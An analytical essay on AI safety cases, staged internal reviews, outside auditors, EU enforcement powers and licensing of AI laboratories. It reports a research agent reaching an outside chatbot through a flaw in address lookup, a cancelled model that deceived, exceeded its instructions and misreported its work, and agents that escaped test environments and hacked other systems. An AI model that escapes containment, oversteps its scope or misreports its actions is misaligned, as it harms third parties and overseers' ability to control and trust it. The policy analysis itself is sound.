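Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection to safety cases in practice is that the people who write, review and use them become complacent and look for confirmation. They recommend recording every doubt in the case itself, and approving the case only when someone has answered each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. OpenAI's dissenting report partly does this. But its author works for the company that wants the training run to continue, so the report would be stronger evidence if an outsider wrote it. Under the guidelines, though, auditors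 should have enough access to check the case.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby also complained that company frameworks tried to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". That objection applies less to the new guidelines, because containment and monitoring are outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would also accept an argument only if nobody could imagine new information that would overturn it. OpenAI doesn't claim to meet that standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity that comes with new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The document therefore approves a training process under supervision but doesn't show that the resulting model is safe.

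### Staged reviews and a cancelled release

OpenAI's November document extends the approach to a model's later stages. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Employees may then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet, internal messages and source code. Protection then depends more on the model's alignment, filters and monitoring. Public release comes last, and outside testers examine the most capable models beforehand. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each move to a new stage.

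These reviews come closer to certifying a product, although the company approves its own product. They resemble Utah's staged pilot, except that each new stage at OpenAI brings new tasks as well as more users, while Utah adds patients with the same complaint. A clean record among employees is therefore weaker evidence that the system will be safe for the public.

The research stage was tested again on September 20, when an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't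 include the time people take to decide, which was probably most of the delay in September. The more useful change may therefore be that the job now stops automatically when monitoring detects an internet connection.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

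This decision about a product is encouraging because the tests stopped a release that the company had planned. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also practical when nobody can state an acceptable failure rate. The known danger is that each model in a series could be slightly worse than the last, with every difference too small to stop a release, unless the company also keeps a fixed minimum standard.

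GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model, exceeded its scope, which is nearly the opposite of the fault in the agent teams. The coders in the sepsis experiment stayed within their scope and let hypothetical patients die. Training a model to stay strictly within its task might improve its score on OpenAI's test but make it a worse member of a team. How much initiative is safe depends on the model's role, so it is hard to test before anybody has chosen that role.

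### Outside auditors and the European Commission

So far, the company that built the model has made all of these decisions. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as part of a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

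An audit of internal controls examines an organisation. The auditor can check that the company holds its safety reviews and that people respond to alerts. These checks are useful because a safety case only protects people if the company follows it. Aviation regulators approve the organisations that design and build aircraft, but they also approve the aircraft. A company could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the procedures called for the wrong tests. OpenAI also supports two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

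Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers are closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to its power to certify one. If the Commission leaves a model on the market, that doesn't mean it has found the model safe.

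The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its European and Californian duties, covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

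### Approving uses and licensing laboratories

Since safety depends on context, a regulator could refuse to certify general-purpose models and approve only particular uses. A hospital might apply to use a model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital knows who will read the summaries, which mistakes could hurt someone and what staff will do if the system fails, so it can carry out the first five steps. It can also limit the model's tools and put guards around the model. Approving particular uses follows aviation's practice with software, and it suits a summarising service much better than certifying the model would.

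Reviewing each use of a model separately would take a lot of work. If a regulator had approved 200 uses of a model and the developer replaced the model four times a year, someone would have to review 800 combinations a year or decide which old evidence still applied. Developers could reduce this work by keeping old versions available and publishing test results that many applicants could use. Bloomfield and Rushby ask which general claims about a model would most help the people who build applications. A measured rate of invented facts in summaries would probably help a hospital more than a general statement that the model is safe.

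A more serious objection is that some hazards arise before any approved use. The main model in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so nobody would have applied for approval to use it. The victims included another company that had no part in the test. Approving uses would also do nothing about stolen models or criminals who don't apply.

Older industries require separate permissions for hazards that arise before a product enters service. A prototype aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and a British nuclear operator needs a site licence before it installs a reactor. A licence for AI laboratories could similarly cover the training and testing of models above some level of ability. Inspectors would check containment, monitoring and the means of stopping a run. They could do this without predicting what people will use the model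 for, because during training and testing it runs on a particular set of computers in a particular building.

The level of ability that triggers the licence would need regular revision. OpenAI wrote most of its framework for such thresholds in December 2023, and by August 2026 it considered the framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

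The two permissions would still leave some hazards uncovered. Suppose one company has approval for an agent that buys supplies and another has approval for an agent that sets prices. When the two agents start to negotiate, they form a system that no one has assessed. Unlike the coders in the sepsis experiment, the agents have no common manager who could make one of them responsible for the result.
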